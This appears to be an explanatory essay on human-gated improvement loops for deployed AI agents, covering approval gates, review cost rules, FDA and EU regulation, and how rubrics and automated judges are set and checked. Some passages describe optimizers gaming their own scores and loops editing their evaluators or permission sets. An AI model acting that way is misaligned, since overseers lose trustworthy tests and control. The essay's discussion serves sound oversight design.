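# Human-gated self-improvement in industry

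## What a human-gated improvement loop is

A human-gated improvement loop is a cycle for repairing an AI system already in use. Agents collect the system's results, look for failures, work out the causes and draft repairs. People decide what counts as a good result, check selected cases and approve what goes live. An agent is a language model that works step by step with tools, such as a document search or a payment system, until it finishes a task or reaches a stopping rule. A gate is a point in the loop where a change must meet a stated condition to proceed, such as reaching a test score or getting a person's approval.

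Companies build these loops because deployed agents fail often and repairing them by hand is slow. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes this work at Uniphore, which hosts agents for other businesses. Someone has to read the records, find the cause, revise the agent, check the revision and deploy it, and this manual process does not scale as agents are added to the platform. Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* reports that the company's own agent product handles more than 11 million calls a day. Even an agent left alone, with no change to its code, can lose accuracy because new kinds of user requests expose gaps in it, as Microsoft pointed out in a November 2026 post.

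### A lasting change, as opposed to a better answer

Wang and Qi count a fix as self-improvement only if it makes a lasting change to the system and was not written by a person. In their running example, an airline agent cancels bookings without asking the customer first, according to its records. If the agent notices the mistake in one conversation and restores the booking, that doesn't count, because the next customer will have the same problem. The loop improves the system when it adds "confirm before any cancellation" to the agent's standing instructions and the edit passes its check and goes live.

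Other researchers define self-improvement differently. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, include systems that only revise their own outputs, but they rank methods by how long the gain lasts. A revised output disappears when the task ends, while an edit to the agent's instructions or tools stays. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, are stricter. They require the loop to run without continuous human supervision after deployment, so a loop that waits for a person at every release would not qualify. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it means that two companies advertising "self-improving" agents may be selling quite different things. For human-gated loops, the important property is persistence, because a change and any mistake in it outlast the conversation that prompted it.

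### One turn of the loop

| Step | Who usually acts |
|---|---|
| Collect production records | Logging software |
| Find failures | An agent; people read samples |
| Diagnose causes | An agent; experts settle doubtful cases |
| Draft a candidate change | An agent |
| Test it | Automated tests, against a standard that people set |
| Approve it | A person |
| Release it | Deployment software, after approval |
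| Watch it | Monitoring software and agents; a person handles serious trouble |

The input to the loop is the trace, a record of one conversation that includes every step between question and answer. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. For each question, the assistant logs the answer, the documentation passages its search returned, the tool calls and a score for the search.

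Agents have most visibly taken over the step of finding failures. At Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, an agent reads around 800 of the previous night's conversations each morning, according to Sentry's *Automated agent triage with Agent Tracing and Claude Routines*. It looks up which tools returned errors, samples examples, rereads some conversations that seemed fine, and files tickets for problems the team is not already tracking. In one report, 83 of 400 sampled conversations had at least one tool error, but the agent under inspection had recovered from most of these errors by trying again. The report found nothing wrong with the final verdicts, based on another AI agent's spot checks of several conversations.

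Knowing that an agent failed is not enough to know how to fix it. *Work Agents* (2026) gives an example in which reports keep missing their deadline because the agent discovers inconsistent inputs too late. Checking the sources earlier may help more than using a stronger model for the drafting. The Argonne team routinely diagnoses failures by checking whether the passages the assistant received contained the answer and, if not, whether the answer existed anywhere in the documentation. If it did, the search needs repair; otherwise, somebody has to write the answer.

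Next, an agent drafts a candidate change, a proposed edit that nobody has released. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* demonstrates this step with a financial analyst agent and a fictional company. Software turns traces and feedback into reusable tests, ranks possible changes by the evidence for them, and writes a handoff file for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to implement. Microsoft sells a similar tool, which InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) listed as in preview.

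The loop alternates between drafting and testing changes, often several times, before a person sees anything. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, report from Google that most failing cases take several attempts before the scores improve. They never let whatever proposes a fix also grade it, because they say an optimizer that grades itself ends up gaming the measure. Fixes should also be tested on cases that the drafting agent has not worked from. *Regimes* (2026) presents a loop with such a held-out test. The loop permanently logs every failure, candidate patch and decision to promote or discard, so that a reviewer can later replay how a change was promoted.

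A human must then approve the proposed change. Melnyk and Dai state the rule for their own tool as "It proposes; you approve." At Argonne, access permissions enforce the same rule. An agent's account can submit edits to the documentation, but only the named owners of those files can merge them. Their approval is meant to trigger a rebuild of the search index, which makes the new text available to users. No such edit had completed this process by the time of the paper, so the gains that Jiang and colleagues report come from offline experiments.

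After release, new traces show whether the failure is gone and whether new ones have appeared. The next cycle then begins. If things get worse, the operator restores the earlier version. Salesforce also recommends turning each validated fix into a regression test, which checks that later changes don't break what already works.

### What a change can touch

Wang and Qi divide an agent into the model's weights, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the skills. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. The system prompt contains the standing instructions, and a skill is a stored procedure for a type of task. Many agents also use a body of knowledge, such as help articles or a product catalog, which someone can correct without changing the rest of the agent. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including prompts, tools, memory and control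 code.

Changes to some of these parts are easier for a person to judge than changes to others. A reviewer can read a new sentence in a prompt and judge it, but nobody can do that with an update to billions of weights, so reviewers have to rely on how the new model behaves in tests. Salesforce similarly argues for leaving the weights frozen because people can see, test and undo each edit to the harness, and because a failed experiment takes seconds while retraining takes days. Salesforce sells a product of this kind, but harness edits are easier to inspect regardless. The company rates changes to what an agent knows as ready for production, and automatic rewriting of an agent's whole workflow as active research.

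### Three arrangements

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of human involvement in the loop. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each update. In a human-on-the-loop system, the system automatically produces updates and the evidence for them, while people audit the results and control release. A closed loop generates, validates and applies its changes without human review.

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop overlap, because a person can control releases in both. Melnyk and Dai call their tool human-in-the-loop, and a developer reviews each proposed fix. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop at the food-delivery company Keeta as human-on-the-loop, although a person approves every release there too. The developer reviews a single edit, while the reviewer at Keeta sees a finished version with its test results. The term "closed loop" can also be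 confusing. Microsoft uses "closed-loop evaluations" for a product in which production results feed back into the next version, but its customers can still control what reaches users.

Nearly all the papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues fall in the human-on-the-loop group. One annotator sorted the papers with the help of keyword rules, and the count covers only published research, so it is weaker evidence of practice inside companies, which publish only part of what they do. OpenAI describes a reviewed loop, in which a developer approves the edit before it merges, as a common starting point. It adds that the same workflow can merge and deploy on its own once developers trust the tests. Salesforce says manual gates can work well for one or two agents, but at ten to a hundred "governed autonomy becomes a must." The company cites no measurements for that threshold.

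An operator can set different approval rules for different kinds of changes. On Uniphore's platform, edits to prompts, tools and skills can go live without human approval if they meet set conditions, while updates to weights require it.

### Approving a change and approving an action

The word "approval" covers two different jobs. A supervisor who approves a $40 refund settles one customer's case, but by approving a new refund rule for the agent, the supervisor settles every later request until somebody changes the rule again.

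The Argonne system has both kinds of gate. Support staff approve each drafted reply to a support ticket before it goes to the user, and the owners of the documentation approve each change to the knowledge that later answers will draw on. A company can have either gate without the other. For example, an agent may pay small refunds on its own while a person must approve every edit to its instructions. If a person instead approves each refund while the instructions change automatically, that person controls each payment, but nobody has approved the rule that decides which refunds the agent proposes.

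The two also differ in how easily they can be undone. An operator who has kept the old prompt can restore it in moments, but that doesn't reverse the refunds the agent paid in the meantime. Wang and Qi therefore argue that a platform has to track such side effects at the tool that carries them out.

### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Bounded improvement changes a system and measures the result against a fixed test outside the system. Open-ended improvement has no fixed external reference, and may also change the test or the procedure that produces the improvements. Chen and colleagues treat this as the central division in the field. People who worry about AI developers handing their research to their own models usually have open-ended improvement in mind.

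An improvement loop can be closed, meaning that it runs without people, and still not be open-ended. Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on a group of agents that played an amusement-park business simulation seven times. Between games, software evaluated the results and rewrote the agents' strategy documents. The score rose from 12,121 to 483,019 with no human intervention and no change to any model's weights. The simulation supplied the score throughout, and the agents could not redefine it. A live business rarely has a measure like that, so the result is weak evidence that the same hands-off approach would work with real customers.

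Some loops do alter their own machinery. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a software development loop in which a periodic review checks how the loop itself is running and files tickets to repair it. One review traced five consecutive stalls to a memory fault in the software that merges changes, and the loop then fixed the fault. People still wrote the specification of what to build, which took roughly 30 to 60 minutes a week once the loop had settled down. The Argonne team likewise revises the rules and prompts that diagnose failures, which are part of its own measurement system. It judges each revision against labels that three experts gave to 150 conversation turns and that nobody may alter during the process. Agreement with those labels rose from 108 turns to 123. The specification and the labels are outside the loops' control, and this keeps improvement bounded more than the number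 of parts a loop may edit does.

An improvement loop can stop being bounded without anyone deciding that it should. Salesforce lists "evaluators" and "permission sets" among the things a loop may change while the weights stay frozen. The human gate depends on both, because evaluators test changes and permission sets restrict what agents can do. If an operator lets agents edit them freely, improvement is no longer bounded, even if each edit looks small.

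None of this amounts to runaway progress. In recursive improvement, each gain makes the system better at producing the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, notes that repeated optimization alone does not establish this. It finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at generating updates, but it does not find that the process reliably accelerates.

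### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. An online retailer runs a support agent that handles 100,000 conversations a month. It answers questions, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds. Automated checks flag 2,000 of the conversations as possible failures. Based on these, agents propose 200 changes to the wording of the prompt, the help articles and, in a few cases, the refund tool. The retailer's reviewers have a total of 150 hours a month for all of this, roughly the hours of one full-time employee.

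The reviewers' 150 hours a month would allow 5.4 seconds for every conversation, four and a half minutes for each flagged conversation if they reviewed only those, or 45 minutes for each proposed change if they reviewed only changes. Reviewing each change for half an hour takes 100 hours, which leaves 50 hours to read 500 conversations at six minutes each. If all 500 are flagged conversations, the reviewers read a quarter of the flagged ones and none of the 98,000 that passed the automated checks. If even 1 percent of those 98,000 contain a failure that the checks missed, the reviewers miss 980 failures a month.

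## Deciding which steps agents may take alone

The retailer has 150 reviewer hours a month for 100,000 conversations and 200 proposed changes, so it has to let agents take most steps alone. It still has to choose which steps to keep for people. Companies and regulators mostly agree that people should approve important releases and set the standard, meaning the rubrics (written scoring guides), reference answers and thresholds that define an acceptable result. They give different reasons, which do not all require keeping the same steps for people. For example, a second AI system could handle approvals if a company only wants an independent test, but not if it wants somebody to answer for the result.

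### Why a system should not set its own test

An improvement loop keeps the changes that raise a score. If the loop can also edit the code that computes the score, the score can go up without the system improving, and nobody reading the score alone could tell. The Gradient Flow newsletter essay *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* describes an experiment in which systems rated themselves as improving while independent tests showed that many were not. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because an optimizer that tries hundreds of edits will find some that only raise the score.

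A score can also accurately measure the wrong thing. Salesforce gives the example of an evaluator that counts closed cases instead of resolved ones, so the agent learns to close cases sooner by giving shorter, less helpful answers. The company considers the definition of "better" a business decision that its owners must be able to inspect and revise. Lotte (2026), in *AI is eating the AI engineering loop*, a post for the monitoring-software company Langfuse, adds that a written target is never complete, because part of what the owner wants exists only as an opinion that keeps changing. An agent left to optimize on its own therefore works toward a target that goes out of date.

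However, Yang and colleagues point out that expert labels are expensive and that human evaluation does not keep pace as systems grow. Once a model performs about as well as its supervisors, their feedback may no longer show it how to improve. The argument for human standards also shows only that the test has to be independent of the system under test. A compiler or a simulator is independent too, and more consistent than a tired reviewer.

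The objection is right about work that the environment can check, such as code, games and chip design, where Gradient Flow expects self-improvement to succeed first. The objection is weaker for a support agent, because a good refund decision depends on what the company wants to offer its customers, and no simulator contains that. The worry about models outgrowing their supervisors also matters less here, since an experienced employee can usually recognize a support agent's mistakes. So there is a good case for people choosing what the loop measures and preventing the loop from changing it, even if they don't do the grading themselves.

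### Who answers for the result

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug manufacturer. According to BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, the company had used AI to write procedures, product specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit, the staff who check such documents. When inspectors asked why the company had never validated its manufacturing process, staff replied that the AI agent had never identified the requirement. The FDA still held the company responsible, and the company has since stopped producing drugs.

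Regulators and courts can penalize a company or a person, but not an agent. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) argues that models can share the work but a person must sign for it. This is only fair if the person also has the authority to refuse, since otherwise the company has just named someone to blame. The FDA's drug center applies the principle strictly. Its acting director, Michael Davis, has said that an expert from the quality unit must review and authorize any AI output before anyone acts on it, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026).

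But a signature doesn't guarantee a useful check. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of deviations, or departures from the expected manufacturing process. An accountable member of the quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client later compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one site's deviations had always been rated medium or low. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. When the model didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated the event low or medium, and the approvers didn't catch that some of those events should have been high.

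Accountability also doesn't settle how much anyone has to read. A company is responsible for what its loop does whether or not a person checked, and a manager can answer for the design of a process without inspecting each output. National Law Review adds that quality staff who might be held responsible have little incentive to review less, even after a tool has proved reliable. Bhandari's client responded by moving the approval, and now requires a formal change and an assessment before the tool is used at a site whose data it has not learned from.

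Drapeau's remedy is to test the reviewers. A company can check whether a reviewer spots a fabricated reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. The result applies only to that person, task and version of the system, so a material update requires a new test. This is awkward for an improvement loop, which exists to produce updates. A retailer releasing dozens of changes a month could not retest its reviewers after each one, and would have to decide in advance which changes are big enough to require a retest.

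### Where expert time does the most good

An expert can read ten conversations in an hour at six minutes each, while an hour spent correcting a rubric can change how software scores every conversation that month. This is the argument for involving people at a few points. Gradient Flow expects human work to move toward choosing objectives, designing evaluations and deciding which risks are acceptable. Lotte divides the job similarly, with agents collecting the traces and running the experiments while people read a sample of traces and review a sample of the evaluations.

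Experts learn what the rubric should contain by reading ordinary conversations, which is Lotte's argument against automating the whole loop. Lotte adds that people who read only flagged traces see only the kinds of problem that somebody already told the system to look for. An expert who spent all their time on rubrics and approvals would slowly lose touch with the cases the rubric covers. Bhandari's example supports this, because no single approval could have revealed a pattern spread over months of ratings.

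So scarcity justifies letting agents do most of the reading, but not all of it. Before cutting the 50 hours its staff spend on conversations, a retailer that needs to save time should look for changes that don't need half an hour of review.

### Four questions about a change

Four questions help to sort the steps that an agent can take alone from those that need a person.

**Can the operator undo the step?** Gradient Flow recommends starting with small changes, such as an update to the agent's memory, because they are easier to understand and reverse than a redesign. The operator also has to consider effects that a reversal won't undo, such as the loss of customers who left because the agent wrongly refused them a refund.

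**How many people would a mistake affect before someone noticed?** An error in a help article that twelve customers read each month does little damage in a week, while the same error in the system prompt reaches every conversation from the moment of release.

**Can software check the result?** A program can check that a link opens or that a price in an article matches the product catalog. A model can estimate whether a reply was fair to the customer, but software cannot settle that question.

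**Does the change touch the standard or the agent's own permissions?** A yes should override the other three answers, because they depend on the tests and limits being sound. For example, undoing a bad rubric edit does not undo the changes that passed under it.

Gradient Flow would not let the loop change permissions, security boundaries, spending limits or release controls at all. Salesforce lets a loop change evaluators and permission sets, but customers can require human approval at any stage. The two positions are compatible if an agent can draft changes to a rubric or permission but not apply them, as with documentation at Argonne.

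For the retailer, the answers might look like this:

| Step | Can the retailer undo it? | Whom would an error affect? | Can software check it? | Standard or permissions? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove exact duplicates from a working copy of the records | Yes, the originals remain | No customer directly | Yes | No | Agent |
| Group flagged conversations by likely cause | Yes | No customer directly | Partly | No | Agent; people read a sample |
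| Repair a dead link in a help article | Yes | Readers of that article | Yes | No | Agent |
| Reword the agent's apologies | The text, but not past conversations | Most customers with a complaint | Partly | No | Agent, within limits that a person set |
| Change who qualifies for a refund | The rule, but not past decisions | Everyone who asks for a refund | Only the arithmetic | No | Person |
| Raise the amount the agent may refund alone | The limit, but not payments already made | Everyone who asks for a refund; the retailer itself | No | Permissions | Person |
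| Edit the rubric that scores replies | The text, but not the changes that passed under it | Potentially every customer | No | Standard | Person |

The same step can move up or down the table depending on where it happens. Removing duplicates from a working copy is harmless, but removing them from the reference set, the fixed collection of expert-labeled cases the retailer uses to measure changes, alters the standard by changing how much each kind of case counts. Near-duplicates are harder to handle than exact ones, because an agent that merges 300 similar complaints into one record may hide how common the problem is.

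### When a review is worth its cost

The middle rows of the table are the hard ones, and there a company can compare what a review costs with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose that a change that passes the automated tests still has a probability p of doing harm, that the harm would cost L, and that reviewers catch a share c of harmful changes. Without a review, the company expects to lose p × L. With a review, it expects to lose p × (1 − c) × L, and it also pays R for the reviewer's time and D for the delay. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. Review the change when

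**p × c × L > R + D**

If a proposed change has a 2 percent chance of causing a $20,000 loss, and reviewers catch 60 percent of harmful changes, a review is worth 0.02 × 0.60 × $20,000 = $240. Suppose the review costs $150: $50 for half an hour of an expert's time, and $100 for two more days of the failure that the change would fix. The company comes out $90 ahead. If the potential loss is only $1,000, the same review is worth $12 and the company loses $138 by doing it. The review breaks even when the potential loss is $12,500.

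The same edit could cause either loss. A faulty refund rule that costs $10 per conversation would lose $20,000 if nobody noticed until it had affected 2,000 conversations, but only $1,000 if monitoring stopped it after 100. Fast detection and easy rollback can therefore replace a review, provided the monitoring would detect this kind of harm. The first three questions also bear on the rule, because reversibility and the number of people affected determine L, and good mechanical checks lower p. An edit to the standard doesn't fit the calculation, because the company uses the standard to estimate p.

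Reviewers also reject good changes. If they reject 5 percent of harmless changes, and each rejected change would have been worth $1,000, a review costs another 0.98 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $49 on average. The $240 review still pays for itself, but the margin falls from $90 to $41.

The rule's result is imprecise because its inputs are hard to estimate. At a 2 percent rate, 200 changes a month would include four harmful ones on average, but a single month could easily have one or seven. A company that estimated p from that month would get 0.5 percent or 3.5 percent, and would value the review at $60 or $420. The catch rate is often even less certain, because measuring it means planting known errors or having someone check the reviewers' work.

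Using averages can also give the wrong answer when the most expensive errors are the hardest to spot. Suppose half of the harmful changes are obvious and cost $1,000 each, and reviewers catch all of them. The other half are subtle and cost $39,000 each, and reviewers catch only 20 percent of them. The average loss is still $20,000 and the average catch rate is still 60 percent, so the rule again gives a review a value of $240. Calculating the two groups separately gives 0.02 × (0.5 × 1.00 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 0.20 × $39,000) = $88, which is less than the review costs. The company would do better to improve the review or find another check for the subtle errors than to keep paying for the current review.

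Rare large losses cause the opposite mistake. Suppose one change in 10,000 leaks customer data at a cost of $5 million. At a 60 percent catch rate, that possibility alone makes a review worth $300, enough to justify reviewing even the change whose ordinary loss is $1,000. But at 2,400 changes a year, the retailer would wait about four years, on average, before such a leak appeared in its records. After a year without a leak, it could rule out only rates above about 1 in 800 with 95 percent confidence, using a standard statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials). At 1 in 800, each review would be worth $3,750.

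Expected value also treats one loss of $5 million as equal to 5,000 losses of $1,000, which is a mistake for a company that the single loss would bankrupt. It is sensible to add a ceiling, so that a person reviews any change whose worst plausible loss exceeds a set amount, whatever its expected value. The loss should also include harm to customers that the company will never have to pay for. Otherwise the rule leads to too little review in the cases where outsiders have most reason to want it.

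### Approving a class of changes in advance

A $150 review is not justified if it would prevent only $12 of harm. But if agents will make 100 changes of the same kind, one review of the whole kind could prevent up to $1,200 of harm. A six-hour expert review at $100 an hour would cost $600, so it would break even if it prevented half as much harm as 100 separate reviews. The reviewer decides what the agents may change and which tests each change must pass, without seeing the individual edits.

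The FDA uses this method for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future modifications for the agency to authorize along with the device. The agency published its first final guidance on these plans for AI devices on December 4, 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August of that year and recommends that a plan describe the modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new marketing submission for each. The FDA's drug center expects an expert to clear every AI output,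 but that expectation applies to documents and recommendations that staff act on, whereas the device plans cover updates to a product.

The retailer could write its own small plan that lets agents correct product dimensions in help articles when the catalog contains the right figure. Each correction must match the catalog and pass the existing regression tests, and software restores the old article if complaints rise. The plan would not let agents change prices, refunds or the tests on their own.

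Such a plan also has to limit the total change. Suppose agents may shorten replies by up to 5 percent at a time as long as satisfaction scores don't fall. Twenty permitted edits could remove nearly two-thirds of the text without anyone approving so large a cut. Measuring each new version against the last one a person approved, rather than against the previous edit, prevents this.

The EU AI Act has a comparable provision for high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit assessment. The provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after any substantial modification. Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change does not count as substantial if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment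 and described it in the technical documentation.

This gate is weaker than the American one in some cases. FDA staff review the device maker's plan, but for most of the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the list of changes. The exception's wording also suits a continuously learning model better than a loop that releases a series of fixed versions, so a company running such a loop can't be sure that the exception covers it.

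Article 14 covers human oversight while a system is in use. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), override the output and stop the system. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organizations using these systems must make sure the people overseeing them are competent. The article is therefore more about controlling what a system does than how it changes, and it does not by itself require a person to approve each update.

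These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Those dates apply to Article 14 itself. Article 43 is in a different part of the Act, but the provider's duty to carry out the assessment is also postponed. A system already on the market before its date will generally come under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterward. An improvement loop makes such a change more likely because edits accumulate, so a private company's hiring tool could start outside the Act and come under it after a year.

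### Europe's draft rule for drug factories

European drug regulators have proposed stricter limits. *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft prepared by the European Medicines Agency and PIC/S, an international body of drug inspectorates, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always return the same output for the same input. Models that learn during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications," and the draft also excludes large language models from these applications.

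A human-gated loop could still fit these limits if it worked on a fixed model, such as a classifier that accepts or rejects tablets. Agents could collect the model's errors and prepare a retrained version. An expert in the process would be responsible for the acceptance criteria, which need approval before testing begins and must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Developers could not have access to the test data. For every later change, the manufacturer would have to document whether the model needs retesting and justify any decision not to retest. The draft does not allow models in critical uses to change themselves between approvals.

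The draft also lets manufacturers test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but they must then monitor that person's training and consistency as they would for any manual process, and they may have to check every output. Bhandari observes in Pharmaceutical Online that most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. Drapeau finds a similar difficulty with the acceptance criteria, because most organizations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to replace.

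Industry has objected to the categorical limit. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, argued in its comments that allowing only fixed models would restrict innovation, and asked regulators to permit adaptive and generative models that manufacturers have rigorously evaluated. The chair of the EMA's inspectors' working group told Cell & Gene (2026) that the feedback favored judging AI by its risk and use rather than the type of technology. The agency then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the agency's questions for experts, including how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, how much human oversight those models would still need with automatic safeguards in place, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of the safeguards.

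The annex is still not final. In Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*, published on November 25, 2026, Roche staff described it as a work in progress. Drapeau reports that the EMA's inspectors plan to give the European Commission a final text by the end of the year. Until the Commission adopts one, the ban on learning models in critical drug manufacturing remains a proposal. The workshop questions suggest that regulators are considering a looser version.

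## Setting the standard that changes are judged by

Before agents can test changes, people have to write down what counts as a good result. Someone at the retailer must decide, for example, whether a polite reply that gives the wrong refund date passes or fails. Experts do this by reading real conversations, naming the failures they find and writing a pass/fail criterion for each kind. They then label a reference set, settle their disagreements and choose the thresholds a change must meet. They should finish this before anyone tests a candidate change, because once they have seen the results, they may be tempted to pick a threshold that a favored candidate already meets.

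### From reading conversations to fixed thresholds

Models can speed up much of this work, but not the first reading. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends annotating 30 to 50 traces by hand before asking a model to group the notes. A model working alone might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although the first is a stability problem and the second is a speed problem, and they need different fixes.

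A criterion should leave graders little to guess. "The reply is helpful" is too vague. A better criterion is "the reply gives the refund amount and arrival date, and both match the order record," because it leaves almost nothing to guess and a program can check it. Other criteria need judgment, such as whether the agent acknowledged a complaint before quoting policy. Companies often score these with an automated judge, a language model used in place of a human grader.

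LLM judges score some criteria more reliably than others. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tested several judges on a set of assistant replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, their reliability was between 0.66 and 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity, but only between 0.40 and 0.68 for coherence. More detailed instructions tended to keep scores consistent across different prompt wordings. But consistent scores can still be wrong, so experts have to label cases to compare them with.

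In *Human judgment in the agent improvement loop*, a guide from LangChain, which sells tools for testing agents, Verma writes that a few hundred labeled cases can be enough if experts choose them carefully. A random sample would not work well for the retailer. If 2 percent of its conversations are failures, 200 random ones would contain about four, which is too few for a useful test. The experts therefore have to add known failures and record how they chose each case. hamel.dev advises checking by hand every label used to test a judge, since a mistake there distorts every later measurement.

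Two experts should label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose a customer returns a jacket on day 31 of a 30-day return period because the parcel arrived late, and one expert passes the refund while the other fails it. If they disagree because the criterion was vague, they can rewrite it. If the company has never decided what to do about late parcels, whoever owns the refund policy has to decide, because a vote among the experts would hide the gap in the policy. The experts then relabel every case that the decision affects.

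The last step is to set the thresholds, which can differ by criterion. The retailer might accept no new errors in refund amounts but tolerate a few more clumsy apologies. The retailer also has to account for how many changes are tested. If a worthless change has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck and agents submit 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A loop that tries many changes therefore needs a stricter threshold than a developer who tries one.

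### Why the criteria change during grading

In practice, nobody can complete these steps once and in order. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people revise their criteria as they apply them, which it called criteria drift. In the study, nine practitioners who had built products with language models used a tool called EvalGen to write tests for a model that picked out well-known people and things in 100 tweets. In EvalGen, a model suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each. The person grades some outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades. Each participant had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

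Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some answers had kept hashtags from the tweets while others had dropped the symbol and kept the name, and had to work out which was acceptable. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One person twice failed an output that they did not think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

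People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover those criteria through grading, so a company can't finish its rubric before grading starts. It can label a first batch, revise the rubric, and then regrade that batch, as teachers do when they adjust a marking scheme partway through a pile of exams.

The study is small, and its participants volunteered through Twitter for sessions of at most 75 minutes. It shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is or whether it fades with time. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it would, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. This is plausible, but the sessions were too short to test it.

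A later study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), found that ratings can also change when the thing people are rating stays the same. People rated research ideas in two waves, and the researchers tuned an automated judge to the ratings from the first. AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, which looked like progress. But an unchanged human-written idea, included as a control, rose by 0.44 points. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the improvement disappeared. Rating research ideas is more subjective than checking a refund, so the drift may be smaller in customer support.

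The retailer can still fix thresholds before testing if it revises the standard only between rounds of tests.

### Checking an automated judge against experts

Suppose the retailer's experts have labeled 200 conversations, and an automated judge then scores the same ones. These numbers are invented:

| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts fail it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
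| Experts pass it | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 8 + 172 = 180 of the 200 cases, or 90 percent. A judge that passed every conversation without reading it would also score 90 percent, because the experts passed 180 of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. The experts fail 10 percent of cases and the judge fails 8 percent. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would fail the same case 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8 percent of the time and both would pass it 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8 percent of the time, so they would agree on 83.6 percent of cases by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be:

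**κ = (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets 0.

The failures a judge misses matter even more in an improvement loop. This judge finds 8 of the 20 failures the experts found, or 40 percent. If agents fixed everything the judge flagged and changed nothing else, it would report no failures, while the experts would still find 12. The 40 percent figure is uncertain because it is based on only 20 failures, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 64 percent.

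These results won't carry over directly to live traffic if the experts added failures to the set on purpose. Suppose only 2 percent of the retailer's 100,000 monthly conversations are failures, and the judge makes both kinds of mistake at the same rates as before. It would catch 800 of the 2,000 failures and wrongly flag about 4,360 good conversations, so only 16 percent of its flags would be correct, compared with half in the reference set. Its raw agreement with experts would rise to 94 percent, while kappa would fall to 0.20.

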